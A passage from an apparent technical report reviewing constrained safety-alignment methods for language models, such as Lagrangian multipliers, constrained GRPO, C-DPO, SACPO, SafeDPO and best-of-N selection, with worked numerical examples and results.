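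The lag can be long. With the settings in the table, if the average cost stayed 2 above the limit, λ would take seven updates to double from 1. If λ had earlier fallen to 0.1, it would take about 114 updates to return to 1, because the rule multiplies the excess by the current λ. The simpler rule, which adds α times the excess to λ, would take 12. The logarithmic rule therefore responds slowly to new harm after a long period of safe behaviour. The moving average adds to the delay because it includes responses from earlier versions of the policy.

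Lag also causes oscillation. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) illustrates this with an example that has one prompt and two possible responses. In this report's notation, response A has reward 1 and cost 0.7, response B has reward 0 and cost −0.3, and τ = 0. The policy stays within the cost limit as long as A's probability is at most 30%. The reference model gives A exactly 30%, so it is the best policy, and the correct multiplier is 1.

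Suppose training starts with λ = 0. The reward pushes A's probability above 30%, so the cost exceeds the limit and λ rises. When λ reaches 1, the reward and the penalty balance. But A is still above 30%, so λ continues to rise and begins to push A back down. λ is highest when A returns to 30%, so A's probability keeps falling, and λ starts to fall only once A is below 30%. The policy and λ therefore reach their correct values, 30% and 1, at different times.

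With a step size of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary updates never settled. The KL penalty damps the swings, but with β = 0.05 it was too weak. A linear approximation near the solution suggests that, if the policy and the multiplier update together, the swings die out only when the multiplier's step size is below β/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. A smaller multiplier step would therefore have stopped the swings in this example, but it would also have lengthened the lag. For a real language model, nobody knows the safe step size in advance.

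Exceeding the limit while training a chat model does little direct harm, because the responses do not reach users. The bigger worry is that the final model's average cost may depend on when training stopped during a swing.

### Getting the final model to settle

Standard theory for these methods often gives a guarantee only for the average of all the policies that training passes through. To rely on this guarantee, a developer would have to keep every version of the model and pick one at random for each response. In practice, developers release the last version, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

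Li and colleagues prove a result about that last version for an optimistic method, meaning one that anticipates the next change before making it. Each cycle first predicts where the policy and the multiplier are heading, and then makes the real updates using those predictions. In their experiments they applied this idea to the multiplier by replacing the latest gradient, g_t, with:

2g_t − g_(t−1)

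This adds the most recent change to the current value. In the table above, the excess went from 2 to 1 to −1. If we ignore the small changes in λ, the second update would use 2 × 1 − 2 = 0, and λ would stop rising as soon as the cost began to fall. The third would use 2 × (−1) − 1 = −3, and λ would fall three times as fast as it would using the current value alone.

The theorem assumes that some policy is strictly within the limit, that the scores are bounded, and that the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability. If training can also set the probability of every response exactly, then after t updates:

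E[KL(π* ‖ π_t)] + (λ* − λ_t)² ≤ Kρ^(t−1)

Here π* and λ* are the solution, K is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The final policy therefore converges to the solution at a steady rate and does not oscillate around it.

A neural network cannot set every probability separately, and it learns from samples. For this case, Li and colleagues prove only that the final policy ends up in a neighbourhood of the best one the network can represent. The size of the neighbourhood depends on the errors in each update and on the minimum probability of a response. That minimum is tiny for long text. For example, a response of 500 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵¹. The bound could therefore be very loose for a real model, and it does not rule out the cost exceeding the limit during training.

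The accompanying experiment used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. The optimistic version finished within the limit with competitive reward, while ordinary training ended with worse safety. But the researchers deliberately made ordinary training unstable by using a policy step size about five times that of Safe RLHF and a λ step size at least twelve times as large. They also used ordinary PPO for the policy, so the experiment tested only the multiplier half of the method. It shows that looking ahead makes training with large steps safer, but not how much it would help at normal step sizes.

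### Constrained GRPO and the order of normalisation

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes the need for a separate model that predicts scores from unfinished text. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and each response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This saves the memory and computation that a constrained version of PPO would use to predict both the reward and the cost.

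A developer can combine the reward and cost scores and then normalise the result, or normalise each score and then combine them. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) argue for normalising first in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. The table compares the two orders for four invented responses with λ = 2. A cost of 1 means that the response breaks a rule.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Advantage if combined first | Advantage if normalised first |
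|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 1.34 | −0.59 |
| B | 4 | 1 | −0.45 | −2.00 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0.45 | 2.00 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 | 0.59 |

Combining the reward and cost before normalising makes the most rewarding response more likely even though it breaks the rule, because the rewards vary much more than the costs and dominate the total. Normalising first puts both scores on the same scale, and both rule-breaking responses become less likely. When costs vary more than rewards, combining first can instead give the cost too much weight. Combining first also makes the shared standard deviation change with λ, so adjusting one multiplier alters the influence of the reward and of every other cost.

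Strictly, only combining before normalising preserves λ = 2 as an exchange rate between the original scores. Girgis and colleagues accept that normalising first no longer follows the original objective exactly. Normalising first does make the effect of λ more predictable, which matters because the training loop relies on λ to bring the cost under control.

Normalising first also makes training react more strongly to a violation when violations are rare. In a group of 16 responses, a single violating response has a normalised cost of 3.9, but if eight violate the rule, each has a normalised cost of only 1. If all 16 do, every response equals the average, so the cost provides no learning signal on that prompt. The multiplier still rises, but this does not help because the group contains no safer response to favour. This could be a serious gap for the most dangerous prompts, unless the model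 sometimes refuses.

The method uses costs of 0 or 1, so τ = 0.01 allows violations in 1% of cases. In a small grid world with lava to avoid and a battery to recharge, combining the reward and cost terms before normalising pushed violations almost to zero, even though the multipliers were small. Normalising first let violations rise towards the permitted 1%, and performance varied less between runs.

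### Results from 2025 and 2026

A harder test used a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that plans a car's path. Girgis and colleagues set limits of 1% on three violations: causing a collision, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction. On new real-world scenes, the trained model's rates were 4.3%, 7.2% and 1.1%. It exceeded all three limits, although its rate of leaving the drivable area had fallen from 21.1% before training. On synthetic scenes that tested its ability to recover from mistakes, the rates were 14.7%, 17.0% and 10.3%.

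Normalising first gave a better overall driving score than combining first, at 0.774 against 0.743 on the real scenes and 0.516 against 0.436 on the synthetic ones. PPO with an adjustable multiplier scored lower than both versions of GRPO on the real scenes, at 0.737, but higher than both on the synthetic ones, at 0.536. GRPO's clearest advantage here is that it needs less compute.

The same paper trained language models on school-level maths problems. The reward favoured short answers, and the limits required answers to be correct and in the right format. With 7 billion parameters, the model trained by normalising first got 88.7% right, against 73.1% for the one trained by combining first. PPO with a multiplier got 89.1% at that size but did much worse with 3 billion parameters, at 64.2% against 80.2%. None of these tests involved harmful text.

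The order of normalisation is not always decisive, however. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limited the average length of a reasoning model's responses, and combined the reward and cost before normalising them. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters used 52% fewer tokens on four maths tests, and its accuracy fell only from 51.06% to 50.28%. The reward was 0 or 1 and the cost stayed between 0 and 1 during training, which probably reduced the risk of one score swamping the other.

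Even so, the model averaged 2,462 tokens on those tests. A second model, with a limit of 1,500, averaged 2,914. The limits applied to the training problems, where the researchers also cut off responses at about 4,000 tokens. The tests allowed up to about 32,000 tokens and included harder problems.

LACONIC also caps λ, because a very large penalty could make a short wrong answer score higher than a long correct one. A cap makes sense when the limit is meant to save computing time. It would be doubtful for a safety limit, because λ could stop rising at the cap while the model was still causing too much harm.

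Multipliers can handle several limits at once. In *ConstrainedSQL*, Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025) trained models to turn questions into database queries. They required at least 95% of responses to meet each of five conditions, such as following the right format and producing a query that runs. Their 3-billion-parameter model beat a method with hand-designed rewards on all three tests, by between 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points when they reran that method themselves. Their 7-billion-parameter model also beat the rerun method, but on one test it scored 61.9%, below the 63.1% that the method's developers had reported.

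The closest result to a safety limit for an agent is in *SafeDojo* (2026), which describes training a vision-language model to move objects with a robot arm without hitting obstacles. To avoid real collisions, the training took place in a learned video simulator, and a second model estimated the chance of contact at each step. The cost was the average of these estimates over the 16 riskiest steps, with τ = 0.2, and the method normalised reward and cost separately. In the main simulated test, the arm completed 53.25% of tasks without a collision, against 45.00% for the best alternative. When obstacles were in positions not used in training, the lead shrank to 49.62% against 49.50%.

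The adjustable multiplier seems to have contributed little to this. On one task, the safe success rate was 48% with λ adjusted and 46% with it fixed. The starting value mattered far more, with rates of 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2 and 26% at 0.6. The lag is again the likely reason. Training lasted only 20 to 100 updates, and at the chosen model's average cost of 0.101, each update would lower λ by about 0.005. Over such a short run, an adjustable penalty behaves much like a fixed one, so someone still has to guess a good starting value.

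That average cost was well under the limit of 0.2, but *SafeDojo* notes that this does not show that the robot meets its real safety limit in use. The cost was estimated in a simulator, and nearly half of the attempts in the main test still failed or involved a collision.

### Use in released models

Dai and colleagues published their data and code, and other researchers now build on their reward and cost models. There is much less evidence from companies. ConstrainedSQL had co-authors at IBM Research, but it fine-tuned public models for an experiment. Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, propose a "Safety-GRPO" with adjustable multipliers, but their language-model experiments test other parts of their framework.

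Girgis and colleagues describe fixed, hand-set weights as common practice in fine-tuning large models. In OpenAI's account of the training behind GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues instead describe multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score. None of these papers reports that a company trained a released model with a cost limit and an adjustable multiplier, though they do not rule it out.

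## Constrained updates from a fixed dataset

Safe RLHF samples new responses throughout training, both to improve the policy and to decide whether to raise or lower λ. In principle, neither task needs new samples, because a formula gives the best policy for any fixed λ. A developer can use this formula to find λ before training starts, then train the policy on stored pairs of responses.

### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

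Fix λ and take a single prompt x. The policy should maximise:

E[r − λc] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Now consider a policy made by reweighting the reference model:

π_λ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β) / Z_λ(x)

Z_λ(x) is the average of the exponential over the reference model's responses to x. Dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

r − λc = β log(π_λ / π_ref) + β log Z_λ(x)

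If we substitute this into the objective, the π_ref terms cancel and leave:

β log Z_λ(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π_λ, so π_λ is the best policy and its score is β log Z_λ(x). Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, give this derivation for the constrained problem. With λ = 0, π_λ reduces to the known solution of ordinary RLHF.

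The KL strength β controls how sharply the reweighting favours good responses. If one response scores 1 higher than another on r − λc, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

### Finding λ without training a policy

Averaging the best score over prompts and putting the limit back in gives the dual function:

D(λ) = E[β log Z_λ(x)] + λτ

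For any λ ≥ 0, D(λ) is at least the score of every policy that meets the limit, because such a policy has λ(τ − E[c]) ≥ 0. If some policy is strictly within the limit, the minimum of D equals the best score that the limit allows, and the λ at that minimum is the correct multiplier.

The search for this point is easy because the slope of D has a simple meaning:

D′(λ) = τ − (average cost of π_λ)

The second derivative of D is the average variance of the cost divided by β, so it cannot be negative. D is therefore convex, and the average cost of π_λ never rises as λ increases. The correct λ is higher if π_λ is over the cost limit and lower (or zero) if it is under.

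*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the fact that D contains only averages over the reference model's responses. A developer can sample some of those responses, score them once, and search for λ using the stored scores. The search has one unknown for each limit, regardless of the language model's size.

### Three possible responses

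Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and β = 1. The table shows the best policy for three values of λ.

| Response | Reward | Cost | Reference model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.38 | λ = 1.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 2 | 1 | 30% | 68% | 50% | 5% |
| Safe answer | 1 | −1 | 20% | 17% | 26% | 49% |
| Refusal | 0 | −1 | 50% | 15% | 24% | 46% |
| Average cost | | | −0.4 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.9 |
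| Average reward | | | 0.8 | 1.53 | 1.26 | 0.59 |

At λ = 0, the unsafe answer has a weight of 0.3 × e² = 2.22. The other two weights are 0.2 × e = 0.54 and 0.5, so the unsafe answer has 68% of the total weight.

One can find the λ that enforces E[c] ≤ 0 by bisecting the interval from 0 to 1. The average cost is −0.12 at λ = 0.5, so λ is too high, and 0.13 at λ = 0.25, so λ is too low. At λ = 0.375 it is 0.002, which is very close to 0.

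The constrained policy is not very safe, since it gives the unsafe answer 50% of the time. The reference model gave it only 30% of the time and met this limit before any training, with an average cost of −0.4. The rate is higher after training because training increases the average cost up to the limit. Reducing the rate to 5% requires a limit of −0.9 and a multiplier λ almost five times as large. Each further tenfold reduction adds about 1.15 to λ.

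### From the formula to the DPO loss

The formula describes the best policy but does not provide a practical way to sample from it, since Z_λ(x) is an average over every possible response. DPO avoids computing Z_λ(x) by comparing two responses to the same prompt. From the rearranged formula, the gap between their scores is:

β log(π_λ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π_λ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x))

Both responses have the same Z_λ(x), so it cancels. In the example with λ = 1.85, r − λc is 2.70 higher for the safe answer than for the unsafe one. The safe answer's probability has grown by a factor of 2.47, and the unsafe answer's has shrunk to a sixth. The difference between the logarithms of these two ratios is also 2.70.

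Putting the expression for the gap into the usual Bradley-Terry loss, with the policy π under training in place of π_λ, gives the DPO loss for one pair:

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − β log(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)))

Minimising this loss fits the policy directly, as though it were a reward model. Training needs only the probabilities that the two models give to stored responses. The policy that minimises the loss is exactly π_λ if the dataset is large enough, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the network can represent any policy.

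The preference labels must reflect r − λc, but annotators rank helpfulness and harm separately. The methods below differ mainly in how they combine the two rankings and choose λ.

### Relabelling the pairs as λ changes

Liu and colleagues' Constrained DPO (C-DPO) needs a reward model, a cost model and a set of response pairs. The two models score every response once. For the current λ, C-DPO marks the response with the higher r − λc in each pair as preferred and trains a policy with DPO. The new policy then writes four responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and C-DPO adjusts λ according to their average cost. After a set number of rounds, the algorithm returns the model with the highest reward among those that met the cost limit.

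C-DPO is only partly offline. The policy learns from stored responses, but λ depends on newly generated ones, and each new λ requires another DPO run.

Liu and colleagues tested C-DPO on Llama-2-7B with 15,000 pairs and a limit of 0. The multiplier started at 0.5 and settled near 0.4.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Ordinary DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
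| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| Safe RLHF, first round | 0.39 | −11.64 |

The model with λ = 0.4 met the limit, but its costs had a standard deviation of 16.7. If they were roughly normally distributed, almost half of its responses would still have a cost above zero. When asked how to smuggle illegal goods across a border, this model gave the steps, while the model with λ = 1 described licences and customs clearance.

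The comparison with Safe RLHF is weak evidence for C-DPO. The Safe RLHF model started from a different base model, and its cost was far below the limit, so it gave up more reward than the limit required. Ordinary DPO is a fairer baseline because it started from the same model as C-DPO, and C-DPO clearly worked as intended in that comparison.

In theory, C-DPO should draw each label at random from the Bradley-Terry model, so that a response with a slightly higher r − λc wins only slightly more than half the time. Liu and colleagues instead always pick the response with the higher score, to save computation. In the three-response example with λ = 0.38, the scores are 1.62 for the unsafe answer, 1.38 for the safe one and 0.38 for the refusal. The unsafe answer would win every comparison, as it does at λ = 0, so the penalty would have no effect. The safe answer would start to win only above λ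 = 0.5. Over thousands of pairs with different scores, these abrupt switches partly average out, which is probably why the method still worked.

### Finding λ first, then training once

Huang and colleagues avoid the repeated training. Their MoCAN algorithm (model-based constrained alignment via dualisation) samples responses from the reference model, scores them with a reward model and a cost model, and finds λ by minimising D. It then samples labels from the Bradley-Terry model for r − λc and runs DPO once. A developer who later wants a different limit can compute the new λ from the stored scores, but must train the policy again.

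The limit can be stated as a margin b by which the trained model's average cost must fall below the reference model's. In the notation used here, τ = E_ref[c] − b, where E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. Shifts in the cost do not affect this limit, so preference pairs are enough to train the cost model. The drawback is that the guarantee is only relative, so a model that is two points safer than a very unsafe reference model may still be unsafe.

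A second version, PeCAN, needs no reward or cost model. It first runs DPO twice, once on the helpfulness rankings and once on the safety rankings, to produce a helpful model π_help and a safe model π_safe. By the formula above with λ = 0, these two models contain the scores:

r = β log(π_help / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

−c = β log(π_safe / π_ref) + a term that depends only on the prompt

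The extra terms do not affect the margin or the comparison of two responses, so PeCAN can omit them. It uses the log ratios as scores, finds λ, and runs DPO a third time to train the final model.

The main experiment tested whether the predicted safety of π_λ matches that of a real trained model. Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts, computed λ for eight margins, and trained a model for each. With λ = 0.75, the predicted safety improvement was 2.82, and the 95% confidence interval for the measured improvement was 2.49 to 3.07. The prediction fell within the interval for six of the eight models, and the other two were safer than predicted. With λ = 0.1, the model was less safe than the reference, as predicted and as in the three-response example.

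These results are impressive for a calculation made before any training. But the prompts came from the same dataset, and the cost model that guided training was also used to measure the outcome.

It is also somewhat unclear what the calculation was estimating. With β = 0.1, small differences in score become enormous differences in weight, so the best of the 128 responses to a prompt usually gets nearly all the weight. The exact π_λ would put much of its weight on rarer, even higher-scoring responses that a sample of 128 would miss. The predictions may have been accurate partly because DPO does not reach the exact optimum either. Huang and colleagues found that with fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, the estimate of λ was too high when the limits were strict. The number of prompts mattered less, and the estimate was stable from about 600 prompts.

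Their theoretical guarantee covers the exact solution computed with imperfect scores, but not cases where DPO fails to reach it. The solution's cost can miss the required margin by at most the typical error in the cost model's comparisons, multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from the reference model.

The main argument for C-DPO's more compute-intensive approach is that it measures the cost of each model it has trained, so it can correct λ if training falls short of the formula. MoCAN has no such step, but a developer could easily add a check at the end, because generating a few thousand responses takes little compute compared with training.

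Each training run took about 15 hours on one A6000 graphics card. PeCAN's three runs would take about three times as long, and its results were slightly worse than MoCAN's. Huang and colleagues attribute the worse results to the two preliminary models, whose log ratios were not accurate measures of helpfulness and safety.

### Training for one goal at a time

The exponential in the formula splits into two factors:

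exp((r − λc) / β) = exp(r / β) × exp(−λc / β)

One can therefore reweight the reference model for reward first and then reweight the result for cost. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, turn this into a method called SACPO. The first step is ordinary DPO on helpfulness pairs, which produces a helpful model π_r. The second step is DPO on safety pairs, with π_r as the reference model and β/λ as the KL strength. If y⁺ is the safer response, the second loss is:

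−log σ((β/λ) log(π(y⁺|x) / π_r(y⁺|x)) − (β/λ) log(π(y⁻|x) / π_r(y⁻|x)))

In the three-response example, the first step gives the unsafe answer a probability of 68%, the safe answer 17% and the refusal 15%. With λ = 1.85, the second step has a KL strength of 0.54 and changes these probabilities to 5%, 49% and 46%, the same as the one-step solution. In theory, the order of the two steps makes no difference.

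This makes SACPO flexible. The helpfulness and safety datasets can have different prompts, and no response needs both labels. Either step can use another loss, such as Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked good or bad. A developer can also skip the first step and start from a helpful model that someone else has published.

SACPO has no method for finding λ, so Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ. They also propose P-SACPO, a variant that requires less computation. It trains one overcautious model with a large λ, then averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. Changing the proportions makes the averaged model more helpful or more cautious without further training.

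Averaging the two models' log-probabilities for whole responses, then rescaling so the probabilities add up to 1, would give exactly π_λ for some λ in between. Averaging the models' parameters only approximates this, and there is no proven bound on the error. The developer still has to test each blend against the limit.

Wachi and colleagues also started from Alpaca-7B. GPT-4 judged helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. SACPO models beat Safe RLHF on both measures when trained with DPO for both steps, or with KTO for helpfulness and DPO for safety, even though the later Safe RLHF models had more and better data. Using KTO for the safety step did much worse, and the researchers could not identify why.

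Reversing the order usually gave similar results but sometimes gave clearly different ones, so the theoretical equivalence only partly holds for real networks. With 83 safety prompts, a measured win rate of 80% is uncertain by about 9 percentage points in either direction, so small differences between the models are weak evidence that one is better.

The theory bounds how far a model can exceed the cost limit when its estimated cost is within that limit. The bound assumes that reward and cost are linear functions of known features of the text. It grows exponentially with the estimation error divided by β. With β = 0.1, a combined error of 0.1 multiplies the bound by about 7, and an error of 0.5 multiplies it by about 22,000. An error in λ enters the same exponent, so a poor estimate of λ can weaken the guarantee as much as a poor cost estimate.

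*Primal-Dual Direct Preference Optimization for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) provides the method for setting λ that SACPO lacks. This method, PD-DPO, first trains a helpful model with DPO. It then trains on cost pairs, using the helpful model's log ratios in place of a reward model, and adjusts λ between rounds. For a given λ, the loss in this second stage is algebraically the same as SACPO's. Adjusting λ requires estimating the current model's average cost, which takes fresh responses and some judgement of how harmful they are. The paper proves bounds on lost reward and excess cost, but in the offline case these bounds depend on how well the preference data cover the responses that matter.

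### Excluding unsafe responses altogether

All of these methods limit the average cost. *SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the stricter problem that Dai and colleagues set aside, in which every response must have c(x, y) ≤ 0. The best policy then gives unsafe responses a probability of zero and reweights the safe ones by exp(r/β). In the three-response example, the safe answer gets 52% and the refusal 48%. The average reward is 0.52, compared with 0.59 when the unsafe answer has a 5% chance, so removing that 5% reduces the average reward only slightly.

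A strict constraint also gives the model less reason to refuse than a limit on the average cost does. Suppose the refusal in the example had a cost of −3. Under the average limit, each refusal could offset up to three unsafe answers with a cost of 1 each. A very low cost has no extra benefit under the strict constraint, because each response counts only as safe or unsafe.

SafeDPO needs pairs ranked for helpfulness and a label that marks each response as safe or unsafe. Before training, it edits the pairs:

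- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so that the safe one becomes the preferred response.
- If both are unsafe, SafeDPO discards the pair.

The remaining step is one run of DPO, with an optional margin Δ. For pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, the loss subtracts Δ from the gap between the log ratios, so training pushes the ratios apart for longer. In theory, the margin does not change the solution, because the ideal gap for such a pair is already infinite.

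The proof that SafeDPO recovers the strictly constrained policy assumes that, for every prompt, the reference model produces a safe response with at least some minimum probability. This assumption is mild, since a refusal is usually possible. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a network that can represent the solution. In practice, SafeDPO can make unsafe responses rarer but can't rule them out, so training only approaches the strictly constrained policy.

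A more practical weakness is that SafeDPO discards pairs in which both stored responses are unsafe. The model learns nothing from those prompts, which may be the ones where it most needs training. An obvious remedy would be to add a refusal to each prompt as the preferred response.

In the main experiment, a cost model classified about 97% of the responses of a 7-billion-parameter SafeDPO model as safe. Across models from 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, the figure ranged from 95.5% to 97.9%. Five people also rated each model's responses to 100 questions, two per question. They gave SafeDPO 0.943 for safety and 0.499 for helpfulness, and Safe RLHF 0.932 and 0.497. These scores are practically identical, which is a good result for a method that needs no reward model, cost model or sampling. The supervised model that both started from scored 0.43 for safety but 0.868 for helpfulness.

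GPT-4, in contrast, rated SafeDPO the most helpful of all the models. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's helpfulness scores partly reflect safety. Wachi and colleagues had noticed something similar, so they tested helpfulness only on harmless prompts. High GPT-4 helpfulness scores on dangerous prompts are therefore poor evidence that a safety method preserves helpfulness.

The swapped pairs seem essential. A baseline that only removed the pairs with an unsafe preferred response gave safe responses to 26.5% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a benchmark for excessive refusals. SafeDPO gave safe responses to all of them. But it fully or partly refused 12.4% of the 250 harmless prompts, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF and 2.4% for SACPO.

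The table compares what each method requires to train a policy.

| Method | Models trained | Labels needed | Sampling required |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward model, cost model, and a policy for each λ | Helpfulness and harm rankings, safe/unsafe labels | 4,000 responses from the new policy for each λ |
| MoCAN | Reward model, cost model, one policy | Helpfulness and harm rankings | About 100 or more responses per prompt from the reference model, before training |
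| PeCAN | Helpful model, safe model, final policy | Helpfulness and harm rankings | The same as MoCAN |
| SACPO | Helpful model, then a policy for each λ tried | Helpfulness and harm labels, which can come from separate datasets | None during training |
| P-SACPO | Helpful model, overcautious model | The same as SACPO | None during training, but each blend needs a test |
| PD-DPO | Helpful model, then a policy for each λ | Helpfulness and harm rankings, and judgements of new responses | Responses from the current policy for each λ |
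| SafeDPO | One policy | Helpfulness rankings, safe/unsafe labels | None |

SafeDPO is the simplest choice for a developer who wants almost no unsafe responses and can tolerate extra refusals. MoCAN is more attractive for reaching a particular average cost, because it calculates λ instead of searching through trained models. With either method, it remains an open question whether a policy learns as well from stored responses as from fresh ones.

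### Applying the multiplier without training a policy

Once λ is known, a developer can leave the language model unchanged and use r − λc to choose among its responses. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, July 2026) presents this method, called LARA. It samples several responses to each of a small set of calibration prompts, scores them, and finds λ by repeated halving, as in the example above. In use, the frozen model writes N responses to each prompt, and LARA returns the one with the highest r − λc, a selection method known as best-of-N.

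The paper proves that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the constants in the bound are extremely large. If rewards and costs never exceed 1 in absolute value, β = 1, and the search covers λ from 0 to 1, the bound requires about 240 million responses per prompt to reduce the part of the error caused by having few responses per prompt to 0.1. In practice, far fewer seem to be enough.

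Chittepu and colleagues seem to overstate their result when they describe λ as the exact solution for methods that choose among whole responses, including best-of-N. Their λ is correct for π_λ, which still gives lower-scoring responses some probability, whereas best-of-N always picks the highest-scoring sample. In the three-response example with λ = 0.38, the unsafe answer has the highest score, so best-of-4 returns it whenever it appears among the four samples. This happens 76% of the time, not 50%, and the average cost is 0.52, well over the limit of 0. With λ = 1.85, the error goes the other way, because best-of-4 returns the unsafe answer only when all four samples are unsafe, which happens 0.8% of the time.

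Choosing one of the N responses at random, with probability proportional to exp((r − λc)/β), would match π_λ more closely. As N grows, the distribution of the chosen response approaches π_λ.

The mismatch may be smaller over many varied prompts. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, the calculated λ (0.6 for Llama) was close to the lowest value at which best-of-N met the limit. Lower values broke the limit, and higher ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily.

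The limit is harder to interpret because, as the paper describes it, the cost model was trained only on comparisons of harmfulness and so has no fixed zero point.

LARA can also guide a model token by token, but then λ is only a heuristic, because the correct probability of the next token depends on the scores of every possible completion, and there are far too many to compute. In the experiments, most of these token-level methods were less helpful than the original model, and best-of-N did better.

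On 1,024 test prompts, best-of-N with the calculated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models. Safe RLHF had the best balance overall. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, changing λ made almost no difference to best-of-N's results. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models, so it may not have been able to detect a trade-off between the two.

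With LARA, a developer can change the limit by recalculating one number. But every reply requires generating N responses and computing two scores for each. For a heavily used model, this could soon take more compute than training a new policy.

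## What changes when the model stops sampling during training

An offline update has no fresh responses from the model being trained, so if the model starts to favour a response that the dataset lacks, there is no label to correct it. The update also has no measurement of the model's average cost, which τ limits and which should determine how λ is adjusted.

### How the loss can fall while the cost rises

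Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and only three responses are possible: a polite refusal, a curt refusal and an unsafe answer. The dataset has one pair for this prompt, in which annotators preferred the polite refusal to the curt one. Each refusal has a cost of −1 and the unsafe answer has a cost of 1. The table shows two policies that could result from the same DPO loss with β = 0.1.

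| | Reference model | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 45% | 89.1% | 20% |
| Curt refusal | 45% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe answer (not in the dataset) | 10% | 10% | 79.8% |
| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Average cost | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.6 |

Both policies make the polite refusal 100 times as likely as the curt one. The loss depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both policies, although only Policy 1 meets the limit E[c] ≤ 0. Reweighting the stored responses by their new probabilities would not reveal that Policy 2 breaks the limit, because both responses have a cost of −1 and any weighted average of them is also −1. MoCAN's prediction would not reveal it either, since it assumes that DPO reaches the exact solution.

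Online training would quickly distinguish between the two policies. About four in five samples from Policy 2 would be unsafe, and the cost model would score them. The KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over the policy's own responses, is also much higher for Policy 2 (1.48 versus 0.57).

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a more extreme example. Its reference model gives two labelled responses 50% probability each and never writes a third. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the losing response has zero probability, so a policy can minimise the loss while writing the third response 90% of the time. PPO cannot arrive at that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite. A real language model gives every response some probability, so in practice the penalty would be large but finite.

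### Why probability can move to the opposite answer

These examples show what the loss permits, but training may produce different results. If training could adjust the score that determines each response's probability separately, DPO would raise the polite refusal's score, lower the curt refusal's by the same amount, and leave the unsafe answer's unchanged. At the same ratio of 100, the unsafe answer's probability would then drop to about 2%. But all responses share the network's parameters, so an update for the two refusals also affects the unsafe answer.

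*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) explains how training a model to prefer one token to another can also raise the scores of other tokens. A language model stores a vector for each token, and the token's score depends on how well this vector matches the model's internal state. The training moves the state in the direction given by the preferred token's vector minus the other's. Any other token whose vector points the same way also gets a higher score.

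If the vectors were single numbers, such as −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and 1 for "Yes", the difference between "No" and "Never" would be positive. Training the model to prefer "No" would then raise the state, and "Yes" would gain the most probability. If the state went from −1 to 1, "Never" would fall from 71% to 4% and "No" from 26% to 11%, while "Yes" would rise from 3.5% to 84%. "No" would still have become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires.

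Something similar happens in real models. When Razin and colleagues trained the small model OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" became more likely.

One experiment used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as better. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Test prompts gave similar results.

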